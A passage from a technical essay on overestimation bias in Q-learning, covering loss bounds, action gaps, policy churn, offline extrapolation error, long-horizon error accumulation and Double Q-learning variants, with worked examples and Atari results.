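Suppose the agent picks action $b$ when $a$ is best. The estimate for $b$ is at most ε too high and the estimate for $a$ at most ε too low, so the true value of $b$ is at most 2ε below that of $a$. The agent can lose this much at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound.

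The guarantee is often too weak to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, as in the example with 10 and 2 actions, it allows a loss of 6, although the states there are worth about 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at that discount factor, every estimate must be within 0.005 of the optimal value.

The bound also depends on the largest error in any state, which the average doesn't give, and it treats uniform and uneven errors alike. If every estimate is 5 too high, the greedy policy is still optimal, but with γ = 0.99 the bound allows a loss of 1,000. Adjusting the proof removes this weakness. Let $w$ be the largest difference between the errors of two actions in the same state. A chosen action can be at most $w$ worse than the best one, so the total loss is at most $w/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero for a uniform error. This version doesn't cover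 later updates, when errors that differ between states can become errors that differ between actions.

Singh and Yee add that a policy can have a small loss and still fail at its task. If the only reward is 1 at a goal 500 steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the starting position has a value of about 0.007, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### When the action gap is large

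If one action is much better than the others, it may still have the highest estimated value even when the estimates are badly wrong. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand) uses this to explain why agents often play almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far from correct. In a state with two actions, the greedy choice is right as long as both errors are smaller than half the gap between the actions' true values, and further accuracy doesn't change it. When the gap is very small, a single wrong choice loses very little value.

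Farahmand uses this to bound the policy's loss in tasks with two actions. He assumes that the share of states where the two actions' values differ, but by no more than $t$, is at most proportional to $t^\zeta$, so a larger ζ means fewer small gaps. The loss is then at most proportional to the largest estimation error raised to the power 1 + ζ. Halving the error halves this bound if ζ = 0 and divides it by four if ζ = 1. In a 500-state chain with γ = 0.95, the largest error shrank roughly in proportion to $0.95^k$ over $k$ rounds of updates, and the loss in proportion to $0.95^{1.85k}$. At these rates, 50 rounds would reduce the error to about 8% of its initial value and the loss to about 1%.

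This seriously limits the argument from uneven errors, and it is consistent with DQN's strong play in Pong despite slight overestimation. But the gaps in Atari games can be very small. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest, a trained network estimated an average gap of about 0.04 between the values of the two best actions, and an average state value of about 15. The order of those actions can change if their errors differ by more than 0.04, which is less than 0.3% of the average state value.

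A small gap also doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the gap measures the value lost by making one wrong choice and then playing perfectly. A greedy agent with a persistent error makes the same wrong choice every time it returns to the state. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward, at the risk of falling into a bad state. Eating once and then abstaining lowers the expected return by ε, while eating whenever possible lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), almost twice as much when γ = 0.99.

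The multiplier can be far larger. Suppose two actions both lead back to the same state, and one gives a reward of 0.01 while the other gives none. With γ = 0.99 the action gap is 0.01, but an agent that always picks the wrong action loses 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Errors just above 0.005 can cause this, so Singh and Yee's bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

The size of the gap between action values doesn't by itself determine whether an agent learns a good policy. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes experiments in which an agent had to learn to walk left along a chain of 50 states. The estimates used features that covered several neighbouring states, so an update in one state affected others. The agent failed with low discount factors, and the usual explanation was that the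 gaps were too small. But multiplying the rewards, and therefore the gaps, by 100 made no significant difference, and neither did adding rewards that raised every action value by 100.

Their alternative explanation is that the gaps differ too much between states. In a chain with a single reward at one end, the gap shrinks by a factor of γ with each step away from it. With γ = 0.8, the gap 49 steps further out is about 56,000 times smaller. An approximation error that is harmless near the reward can then determine which action is chosen in every state at the far end. Multiplying all rewards by 100 doesn't help, because in a linear method like this one the errors grow along with the gaps. The policy depends on how the error in each state compares with the gap there, which one average for the whole task can't show.

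### When actions share their errors

Another objection is that errors in the action values may largely cancel when actions are compared, because a network computes all the values with the same layers. The *dueling network* of Wang and colleagues takes this sharing further by estimating one value for the state and a separate adjustment for each action, then adding the two. Any error in the state's value is the same for all its actions, so it can't affect the choice between them.

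"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports a test of the dueling network on a maze of three connected corridors, where the exact action values could be calculated. With five actions, the dueling network learned about as fast as an ordinary network. With extra actions that did nothing, bringing the total to 10 or 20, it had smaller errors than the ordinary network. Sharing one estimate of a state's value across actions evidently helps when many actions have similar values.

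But an error shared by all the actions in a state cancels only when the agent compares those actions with each other. If the value of one next state is 0.4 too high and that of another is correct, the errors in the values of the two actions leading to them will differ by 0.36 when γ = 0.9, however well the agent ranks the actions within each state. Wang and colleagues therefore stress that bootstrapping methods need good value estimates in every state, even those where the choice of action doesn't matter.

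A better version of the objection is that the next states are often alike. An Atari action lasts four frames, so two actions usually lead to nearly identical screens, and the network probably makes nearly the same error on both. The errors would then mostly cancel in the formula above. But the true values of such similar states are usually close as well, so the action gap is also small. Whether the agent chooses correctly depends on whether the difference in errors is smaller than the action gap, and general reasoning can't settle that. Thrun and Schwartz conceded that real approximation errors depend on each other in ways that are hard to quantify.

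### How often the greedy action changes

The rankings are delicate enough that a single training update can change which action comes first. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared a network's greedy actions before and after one update, on states from the agent's replay memory. They tested Double DQN and R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network, on 15 Atari games. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2.

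Late in Double DQN training, when the scores had stopped changing, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update. Each update uses only 32 records, so nearly all of these changes occur in states that the update didn't include. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 researchers how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

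Most changes were between actions that weren't equivalent, so ties between buttons with the same effect don't explain this. Small gaps between action values seem to contribute. Changes were less frequent when Schaul and colleagues used *advantage learning*, which lowers the target for an action by a fraction α of the distance between its estimate and the highest estimate in that state. With exact values in a table, this divides every gap by 1 − α without changing which action is best, so α = 0.5 doubles the gaps.

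Bellemare and colleagues had earlier compared advantage learning with DQN on 60 Atari games with random action repeats. Advantage learning scored significantly higher in 37 games and significantly lower in one. In a recorded episode of Space Invaders, its action gaps were much larger than DQN's, and its value estimates were lower and more realistic. Because both changed together, we can't tell from the scores which one helped. The method also shows that uneven errors can be useful, because it deliberately undervalues inferior actions.

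Because the greedy action changes so often, errors are probably often as large as the gaps between the values of the best actions, but many of the changes may be harmless. In Pong, the greedy action kept changing while the agent played about as well as possible. Schaul and colleagues note that many different policies can earn the same return, for example when a character is falling and the controls have no effect. The changes can also help the agent explore.

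The maximum in the target does not seem to cause these changes in the greedy action either. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network to predict achieved returns instead, without bootstrapping, the greedy action changed about as often. It changed far less often when they trained only a linear layer and froze the rest of the network. They attribute the changes to noisy updates in a network where every update can affect every state. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in the values alter the policy, which in turn affects later value updates.

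## When acting on an overestimate corrects it, and when it cannot

An agent tends to choose an action it overrates, and the result may show that the estimate was wrong, but an underrated action gets no such test. Overestimation could therefore be the safer kind of error, and some exploration methods are designed to produce it.

### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* is an exploration method that adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions the agent has tried less often. A common bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Suppose an agent has tried one action 100 times and estimates its value at 1.0, and has tried another 4 times and estimates its value at 0.8. The bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 raise these estimates to 1.1 and 1.3, so the agent tries the second action again. If 0.8 was right,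 the second action's bonus shrinks to 0.29 after eight more tries, and the agent goes back to the first action.

Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing this bonus with the overestimation in Q-learning, which they call "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". The bonus is largest when the agent has little data, and fades as data comes in. Q-learning's overestimation appears only after updates, because it enters the estimates through the target. In the roulette example, the agent had updated its estimate for each bet 100,000 times and still overvalued every bet by more than $22. A bonus of 1/√n would have fallen to about 0.003 by then.

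A bonus also goes to the actions the agent knows least about, whereas the maximum tends to select estimates that happen to be too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues accept that extra value might do no harm if it were concentrated in states the agent should learn more about, but nothing in the Q-learning target concentrates it there.

### What a trial can correct

The best argument for overestimation is that it leads the agent to try the overestimated action and gather evidence that the estimate is too high. Suppose two actions end the game with rewards of 1 and 2, and each try moves an action's estimate halfway to its reward. If the agent estimates the worse action at 5 and the better one correctly at 2, it tries the worse one and that estimate falls to 3, then 2, then 1.5. After at most three tries, the agent prefers the better action.

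Now suppose the agent correctly estimates the worse action's value at 1 but underestimates the better action's value at 0. A purely greedy agent will never try the better action, so the estimate for that action will stay at 0. If the agent instead acts at random 10% of the time, it will pick the better action about once in 20 steps. An agent that learns by acting can therefore correct an overestimate quickly, but an underestimate may last much longer.

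This works well here because the target is the reward alone. When an action leads to another state, the target also includes the estimated value of that state. Repeating the action can't bring its own estimate below that target, so the agent has to correct the next state's estimate first.

### A region with random rewards

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, built a small problem in which overestimation can either help or hurt. Every episode starts in state A, where going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0, but leads to state B, which has eight actions. Each of these ends the episode with a reward of μ plus a random number between −1 and 1. There is no discounting, so going left is worth μ on average. The agent keeps its estimates in a table, starts them close to 0 and acts at random 10% of the time.

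With μ = 0.1, the agent should go left, and Q-learning learned this fastest. Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. With μ = −0.1, the agent should go right. All the methods learned to do so, but this time Double Q-learning was the fastest. (The paper's text gives the two values as 1 and −1, and a figure caption gives 0.1 and −0.1. The smaller values make more sense, because with μ = 1 no reward in B could be below 0, and even badly underestimated actions would rarely look worse than going right.)

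In both cases the highest of the eight noisy estimates in B tends to be above μ, which makes going left look better than it is. This bias depends on the randomness of the rewards and the number of actions, not on whether B is worth visiting, and it helped when B happened to be the better place to go.

Double Q-learning fails here even though the eight actions are tied, because a double estimator is unbiased for tied options only when the data don't depend on the estimates. Here, a few unlucky rewards can make going left look worse than 0. The agent then goes left in only 5% of episodes, so it has few chances to correct the estimate. This is probably the same problem as in the example with rewards of 1 and 2.

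Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Balanced Q-learning*. With μ = −0.1, Q-learning at first went left too often and took about 4,000 episodes to recover, a long time for a problem with two decisions. A rough calculation suggests that it recovered because the overestimate was smaller than the 0.1 lost by going left. With their step size of 0.01, random rewards would make each estimate in B fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the agent tried all eight actions equally often, the highest estimate would be about 0.06 too high on average. With μ = −0.03, the same error could make going left look better indefinitely, because each update would renew it.

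Karimpanal and colleagues also derive a second reason the bias can help, unrelated to exploration. After $m$ updates with step size α, a fraction $(1-\alpha)^m$ of the initial error remains, and any bias in the targets is added to it. With α = 0.01, 37% of the initial error remains after 100 updates. If going left is worth 0.1 and its estimate starts at 0, correct targets bring the estimate to 0.063, while targets that are 0.05 too high bring it to 0.095, which is closer to the true value. If going left is worth −0.1, correct targets bring the estimate to −0.063, but the biased targets bring it only to −0.032.

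So part of the benefit comes from where the estimates start. If they had all started at 1, an upward bias would have kept them further from the true values in both versions of the problem.

The result doesn't carry over directly to deterministic games, where the errors come from the network and not from random rewards. There is no general reason to expect a network's errors to be largest in the places most worth exploring.

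### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from records of earlier behaviour, such as a person steering a robot, and takes no actions of its own during training. It therefore can't test an action it overrates, and the maximum in the target will often select an overrated action that the dataset doesn't contain.

Consider a deterministic game with two states. In X, *go* gives no reward and leads to Y. In Y, *stop* gives a reward of 1 and *jump* gives 0, and both end the game. With γ = 0.9, going is worth 0.9. The dataset contains records of going and stopping, but none of jumping. The network still produces an estimate for jumping, by extrapolating from other states and actions. Suppose this estimate is 3. Training then proceeds as follows:

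1. To compute the target for going, the algorithm takes the highest estimate in Y. The estimate for stopping is close to 1, so the maximum is the estimate for jumping.
2. The target for going is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 instead of 0.9, and training raises the estimate to this level.
3. The network uses the same weights for every state, so this update also raises the estimate for jumping.
4. The next target for going is therefore higher still.

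No record contains a jump, so no target ever pulls that estimate down. If the estimate for jumping rises by half as much as the estimate for going each time, the two develop like this:

| | Estimate for going in X | Estimate for jumping in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| After round 1 | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| After round 2 | 3.51 | 4.31 |
| After round 3 | 3.87 | 4.49 |
| Limit | 4.17 | 4.64 |
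| True value | 0.90 | 0 |

The estimate for going ends up more than four times too high, even though every record is correct. By then the network fits its targets perfectly, so the training loss doesn't reveal the error. The estimate for going would reach 18.9 if the estimate for jumping rose by as much, and both would grow without limit if the estimate for jumping rose by more than 1.11 times as much.

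After training, the agent would jump and earn nothing. An agent that learned by acting would already have jumped during training, received 0 and begun to lower its estimate. DQN's replay memory also holds old records, but the agent keeps adding new ones, so an action it starts to overrate soon appears among them.

In a larger problem, the maximum is taken over many such estimates. If a state has 18 actions and the data contain only one of them, the network has to extrapolate for the other 17. More data from the same behaviour won't help if that behaviour never takes the missing actions.

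Fujimoto, Meger and Precup studied this problem, usually called extrapolation error, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), as did Kumar, Fu and colleagues in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019). *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it among the fundamental constraints on offline learning, because values and policies can come to rely on actions that the data don't support.

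### Pessimism about untried actions

*Pessimistic value learning* lowers the estimates for actions that the data don't support. One way is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with these estimates. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is an early example.

In the game with X and Y, pushing the estimate for jumping below 1 is enough. The maximum then selects stopping, and the target for going is 0.9, which is correct. Even an estimate of −5 for jumping would do no harm. The method makes the errors less even, but in a direction that keeps the agent to actions it has evidence about.

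The disadvantage of pessimism is that a good action may be missing from the data. If jumping were worth 5, a pessimistic agent would still stop and collect 1. The dataset would be the same, so the data alone can't show which case the agent is in. An agent that can act during training may do better to guess high and test the guess, but an offline agent can't test it until after training, when a mistake may be harmful.

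Other methods limit the choice of actions instead of lowering their estimated values. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to imitate the recorded behaviour, draws several candidate actions from it and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. The candidates resemble actions in the data, so their estimates should be more reliable. This doesn't eliminate maximization bias, because the agent still takes the maximum of imperfect estimates.

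### Errors that build up over a long horizon

Even a dataset with every action in every state doesn't guarantee accurate values. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a deterministic task called a combination lock. The lock has H states in a row, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the last state, and rewards are not discounted. The order of the states and the correct action in each are random but stay fixed once the lock is created, so the network has to memorize the whole combination.

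Two versions of DQN were trained on fixed datasets, for locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The first used the ordinary target, which combines one reward with the estimate for the next state. The second added up the rewards of 64 recorded steps before using an estimate. In the longest lock, information from the goal passes through about 4,096 estimates to reach the start in the first version, but only about 64 in the second.

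Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the ordinary one had much larger errors in its values, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew. The errors increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network helped little or not at all.

In this task, the errors are largest in the first states, where the action gap is smallest. A wrong action in the $i$-th state wastes $i$ steps, so the action gap there is $i$. In the first state of the longest lock, the gap is 1 and the correct action is worth about −4,095. An agent that ranks the two actions wrongly there never leaves that state.

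Xu and colleagues explain the build-up with an identity that holds for a deterministic chain with no discounting and a known value at the end. If $e_t$ is the Bellman error at step $t$, the value error there is

$$\Delta_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{H-1}.$$

Suppose each Bellman error is 0.1 in size and the lock has 4,096 states. If the signs are random and independent, the typical value error at the start is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. If the signs are all the same, the value error is about 410. Xu and colleagues assume that the Bellman errors average zero, which gives the smaller figure. A maximum that repeatedly inflates the targets would tend to push all the Bellman errors in the same direction.

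In their own tests on a similar lock, the error of the ordinary method grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. Accumulation alone can't explain this, because on a lock eight times longer, Bellman errors of unchanged size would raise the value error by a factor of only about 2.8 if their signs were random, or 8 if their signs were the same. The Bellman errors must have grown too, perhaps because a million updates weren't enough to learn the longer lock. Both groups measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so these experiments are evidence that errors build up, but not that they are always overestimates.

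Using more recorded rewards in each target can make values too low. Xu and colleagues replaced some of the later actions in 64-step records with wrong ones. At the lowest rate, 0.2% of these actions, the 64-step method failed badly even though 88% of the records contained no wrong action. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start, which loses about 2,000 steps of progress on average in a lock of 4,096 states. The target then counts that loss against the first action in the record. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't average out this error.

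Their own method extends a target through a recorded action only if the network values that action at least as highly as the best sampled candidate. It had the smallest errors at every lock length, but it depends on the network ranking the actions correctly. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* objects more generally to learning from short segments. It argues that fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data.

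Park and colleagues also tested whether a much larger dataset would solve the problem in simulated robotics. In one task, a robot arm must press buttons to solve a puzzle. They compared SAC+BC, a standard offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, with a version that sums several rewards in each target. The table gives each method's success rate, averaged over five goals.

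| Recorded steps | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with multi-step targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% |

A thousand times more data made no difference to the standard method. In a harder task, moving several cubes, both versions scored 0% with every dataset. A method that imitated the data by first choosing subgoals reached 27% there with a billion steps, so errors in the values can't have been the only obstacle.

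Acting during training doesn't always prevent large errors over a long horizon either. In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) trained DQN on CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step for up to 200 steps. With γ = 0.999, the optimal value of the starting position is about 181, but DQN's estimate was 1,459 higher, at about 1,640. Some of this error may arise because the network's input doesn't include the time left, so it can't predict the cutoff. That can't explain all of the error, because even an endless game would be worth only 1,000.

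The agent still played well. It played just as well with γ = 0.97, when its estimate was only 3.5 above an optimal value of about 33. These are preliminary results from one simple game in which every step brings a reward. A lower discount factor would be less suitable for a task with a distant goal.

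## Whether reducing overestimation improves the policy

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation caused DQN's collapse in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, because changing one term in the target lowered the estimates and raised the scores. If this is true in general, agents with greatly inflated estimates should play badly, and methods that reduce overestimation further should produce better policies. Later experiments often support both predictions, but with important exceptions.

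### Four targets

DQN and Double DQN both use a target network, so comparing them can't show how much stability comes from the target network and how much from the bias correction. Van Hasselt and colleagues separated the two effects in a 2018 study. Computing a target involves choosing the next action and estimating its value, and each step can use either the current network or the target network, which is an older copy.

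| Target | Network that chooses | Network that values |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current |
| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | Older | Older |
| Inverse Double Q-learning | Older | Current |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | Current | Older |

Inverse Double Q-learning corrects the bias but takes its values from a network that changes with every update. Comparing it with plain Q-learning therefore shows the effect of the correction alone.

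The researchers tested each target with 1, 3 or 10 recorded rewards before the estimate, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay memory, which gave 336 combinations. They ran each combination three times on each of 57 games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the length of the 2015 runs.

Estimates went beyond the possible maximum of 100 (*soft divergence*) in 61% of runs with Q-learning and 33% of runs with Inverse Double Q-learning. The two targets that take their values from the older network were the most stable. Estimates did not grow without limit in any run.

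The drop from 61% to 33% is good evidence that using one network for both jobs makes extreme estimates more common. But target Q-learning, which has no bias correction, was more stable than Inverse Double Q-learning. Fixing the next-state values for a while evidently prevented more extreme estimates than the correction did. (These rates don't show how often milder overestimation occurred.)

### Values that explode without a maximum

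Estimates can also explode when the target contains no maximum. Sutton and Barto use the term *deadly triad* for the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning from data that doesn't match the policy the agent is evaluating. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate it with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that has two states and no choice of action. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The approximator has a single weight $w$ and estimates the two values as $w$ and $2w$.

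Suppose $w$ is 1 and γ is 0.99. The target for the first state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, but its estimate is only 1, so training raises $w$. This also raises the estimate for the second state, which raises the next target. If the algorithm updates only the first state, $w$ grows forever, and a target network slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If the algorithm also updates the second state as often as the agent would visit it, $w$ falls to 0.

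If $w$ starts out negative, it falls forever instead. The deadly triad therefore amplifies errors of either sign, while the maximum in Q-learning makes positive errors more likely. When the approximator in the 2018 study had a second weight, the values first rose sharply and then returned to 0, much as the Atari estimates often did.

The other variations in the Atari experiments changed how often this kind of feedback occurred:

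| Change to Q-learning | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 recorded rewards in each target | 94% | 21% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritized sampling | 52% | 77% |

Prioritized sampling draws records with large errors more often, so the training data matches the agent's own behaviour less well. It raised soft divergence in Double Q-learning too, from 2% to 23%, so correcting the target doesn't remove the instability.

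The effect of ten-step targets fits both explanations. If every maximum is too high by $b$, one-step estimates can end up 99 times $b$ too high when γ = 0.99. With ten recorded rewards in each target, the algorithm takes a tenth as many maxima along the same path, and the limit becomes

$$\frac{b\,\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}} \approx 9.5\,b.$$

Longer targets reduce the accumulated bias by a factor of about ten, even though the maximum is unchanged. They also weaken the feedback between an estimate and its own target, which would help if the deadly triad were the cause.

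### High values and good play

Settings with soft divergence generally had lower scores in the 2018 study. One-step targets often gave unrealistic values and poor play, while ten-step targets gave more realistic values and better play. But ten-step targets also pass rewards back to earlier decisions faster, which could improve play even if the estimates had no bias. This weakens the evidence that reducing overestimation improves the policy.

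Network size was an exception to this pattern, since larger networks soft-diverged more often under Q-learning, yet the best scores also came from larger networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because extra capacity might make a network behave more like a lookup table. With Double Q-learning, the rate of soft divergence stayed at about 10% for all sizes.

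In some Q-learning runs, the agent played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, ten times the highest possible value. Van Hasselt and colleagues infer that the ranking of the actions was roughly intact in these runs. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the ranking. Their plots show the median largest estimate and the median score over 57 games, so the games with the highest estimates may not be the ones with good scores. The largest estimate in a run may also come from a state that the agent rarely visits.

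The best of the 336 settings used ten-step targets, a large network, uniform sampling and the plain Q-learning target, with neither the bias correction nor a target network. Choosing the top scorer from so many settings favours lucky ones, so this doesn't show that the correction hurts. But if overestimation always did serious damage, an uncorrected target would be unlikely to come first.

This result is limited by the length of the 2018 study's runs, which ended at about 20 million frames. According to *Averaged-DQN*, that is roughly when DQN's performance in Asterix stopped improving, and it later began to deteriorate. The 2018 study's best setting scored 2,104 in Asterix, compared with 6,012 for the fully trained DQN agent. We therefore don't know whether the study's uncorrected agents would have collapsed later.

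### Training two value functions

Double DQN's two sets of estimates share many of their errors, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed Deep Double Q-learning to make the two sets more independent. They identify three features of the original table method:

1. One set of estimates chooses the next action, and another values it.
2. The algorithm trains both sets, and each learns from targets that take their values from the other.
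3. The two sets learn from different data.

Double DQN has only the first feature. Deep Double Q-learning trains two value functions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and keeps an older copy of each. The target for the first is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2^-\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1^-(s', a')\big),$$

and the target for the second swaps the two. In the main version, the functions share all the hidden layers of one network and have separate output layers. At each update, the algorithm draws a different batch for each function from the same replay memory.

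Nagarajan and colleagues compared the new method with the tuned version of Double DQN on 57 games, with five runs per game. The new method overestimated less in 42 games and scored better over the course of training in 47. Its aggregate score was 31% higher, measured as the mean of the middle half of the human-normalized scores so that a few extreme games can't dominate it. These games had sticky actions, so the result extends the 2015 argument to random environments but doesn't test it directly in deterministic ones.

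The two counts imply that overestimation fell and scores rose together in at least 32 games, and that scores rose in at least five games without any reduction in overestimation. Other differences between the algorithms could have helped raise scores. For example, the agent acts on the average of two estimates, and learning two sets of values may improve the hidden layers they share.

In two further versions, the functions share less. In one, they share only the layers that detect patterns in the image, and in the other, they use two separate networks.

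| What the two functions share | Average bias | Aggregate score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | Usually positive | +31% |
| Pattern-detecting layers only | Lower, often negative | +32% |
| Nothing | Lowest, often negative | +23% |

The version with separate networks had the lowest estimates but did not play best. Nagarajan and colleagues then separated the data too, giving each function its own replay memory of half the usual size. On 11 games, this brought the main version's bias closer to zero but slightly lowered its scores. In the version with separate networks, it pushed the bias down further and substantially hurt performance.

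Results for single games vary a great deal. These are average scores at the end of training:

| Game | Double DQN | All hidden layers shared | Pattern-detecting layers shared | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 13,372 | 22,896 | 26,852 | 27,554 |
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 30,658 | 9,693 |
| Alien | 2,805 | 4,315 | 3,483 | 1,811 |
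| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 6 | 0 |

In Asterix, the game used in 2015 as evidence that overestimation harms the policy, scores rose with each change that made the value functions more separate. But scores fell in H.E.R.O., and the agent with separate networks scored zero in Venture.

None of this shows that the lower estimates themselves caused the damage. Separate networks can't learn useful patterns from each other's training, and separate memories leave each function with half the data. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that making the functions more independent has to be balanced against its effect on the rest of training. Any attempt to measure the harm from overestimation by removing it has the same problem, because the fix usually changes something else too.

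### Large errors and similar policies

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* avoids some of this difficulty with a simpler experiment, which simulates approximation errors by adding normally distributed noise to the estimates at every update. The experiment used 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no true value exceeds 100. After 50,000 rounds, the researchers compared the estimates with the optimal values, and the learned policy's returns with the optimal returns.

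| Method | Average value error | Return lost by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +33.15 | 0.73 |
| Double Q-learning | −16.36 | 0.68 |

Q-learning greatly overestimated action values and Double Q-learning greatly underestimated them, but their policies were almost equally good. With this discount factor, a constant excess of about 0.33 per step produces an error of 33. A third method, proposed in the paper, had an average error of about 0.5 and lost about 0.62. Removing nearly all of the bias therefore improved the return by about 0.1.

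The paper's explanation is that these problems have many near-optimal policies because the states are strongly connected. Each action can lead to any of five states, half of the total. This probably also makes the errors more uniform, because every target averages over several next states. According to the paper, however, accurate values would matter much more in tasks where an early choice leads to separate branches.

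### How underestimation can trap an agent

The same paper gives a deterministic example in which underestimation does serious harm. In the first of two states, the agent can stay and earn 1.1, or leave and earn 1. Leaving takes it to the second state, where both actions earn 1 and keep it there. With γ = 0.99, staying in the first state forever is worth 110, and leaving is worth 100. Each update adds a random error between −1 and 1 to every estimate.

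These errors look harmless next to an action gap of 10. But suppose the agent currently values the first state at only 100.16. Double Q-learning then works as follows:

1. The target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and the target for leaving is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.
2. The gap between them is only 0.26, so the random errors often reverse their order. The first set of estimates picks staying 62% of the time.
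3. The second set values the chosen action without bias, so the average new value is 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16.

The agent is back at its starting estimate, which updates don't correct because it is accurate for a policy that stays only 62% of the time. The correct value of 110 is also a stable solution, but the agent needs a run of lucky errors to reach it. In a simulation of this problem with normally distributed errors, nearly a third of 1,000 runs hadn't found the best solution after 200,000 rounds.

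Ordinary Q-learning does no better here. The second state has two tied actions, so by Thrun and Schwartz's formula each maximum there is too high by a third on average. This raises the state's estimated value from 100 to about 133. Leaving then also looks worth 133, above the 110 that staying is truly worth. The estimate for the first state rises to a similar level, and the agent prefers to stay only about 60% of the time. In this example, Q-learning has no solution where the agent reliably stays. Double Q-learning has one but may not reach it.

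A position in Zaxxon may be a real case of such a trap. For a long time, the Double DQN agent could not fly through a gap in a wall. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* suggests that enemies often attack the aircraft on the other side, so the agent has little data from there and its estimates are unreliable.

To help the agent escape, the paper sets a lower bound on the target. The algorithm builds a table from the replay memory, treats identical screens as the same state, and calculates the best value achievable with the recorded actions. The target then uses the higher of this value and the network's estimate. This method outperformed Double DQN in most of the Atari games tested, even though it raises the targets. But the table also makes the targets less variable and can pass rewards back faster than the network, so less underestimation may not be the only reason for the improvement.

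### Averages, minima and adaptive corrections

Double Q-learning is one of several ways to reduce the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. *Averaging* takes the mean of several estimates for each action before choosing the highest. If the errors are independent, the mean of two estimates has a standard deviation about 29% smaller than that of a single estimate, and the overestimation shrinks by the same proportion. Another method takes the *minimum* of several estimates for each action. This lowers the value most where the estimates differ most, so it can turn overestimation into underestimation.

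These methods differ in how they affect the average bias and how much the bias varies between states. Suppose one state has two tied actions and another has ten, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary maximum is too high by 0.56 in the first state and 1.54 in the second. Using the average of two estimates reduces these biases to 0.40 and 1.09, while using the minimum of two changes them to −0.10 and 0.67. The minimum brings the bias closer to zero in both states, but averaging leaves a slightly smaller difference between them, which could mislead an agent choosing between the two states.

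*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* reports a similar pattern in its tests with many actions, where the rewards are random and the correct value is 0. The paper also proposes a compromise between Q-learning and Double Q-learning, which takes the K best actions according to one table and uses the highest value among them in the other table. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and with K equal to the number of actions it is close to ordinary Q-learning.

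| Method | Estimate with 40 actions | Estimate with 80 actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 32.84 | 39.60 | 6.76 |
| Double Q-learning | −40.23 | −53.48 | 13.25 |
| Average of two estimates | 21.46 | 24.64 | 3.18 |
| Minimum of two estimates | 8.51 | 12.19 | 3.68 |
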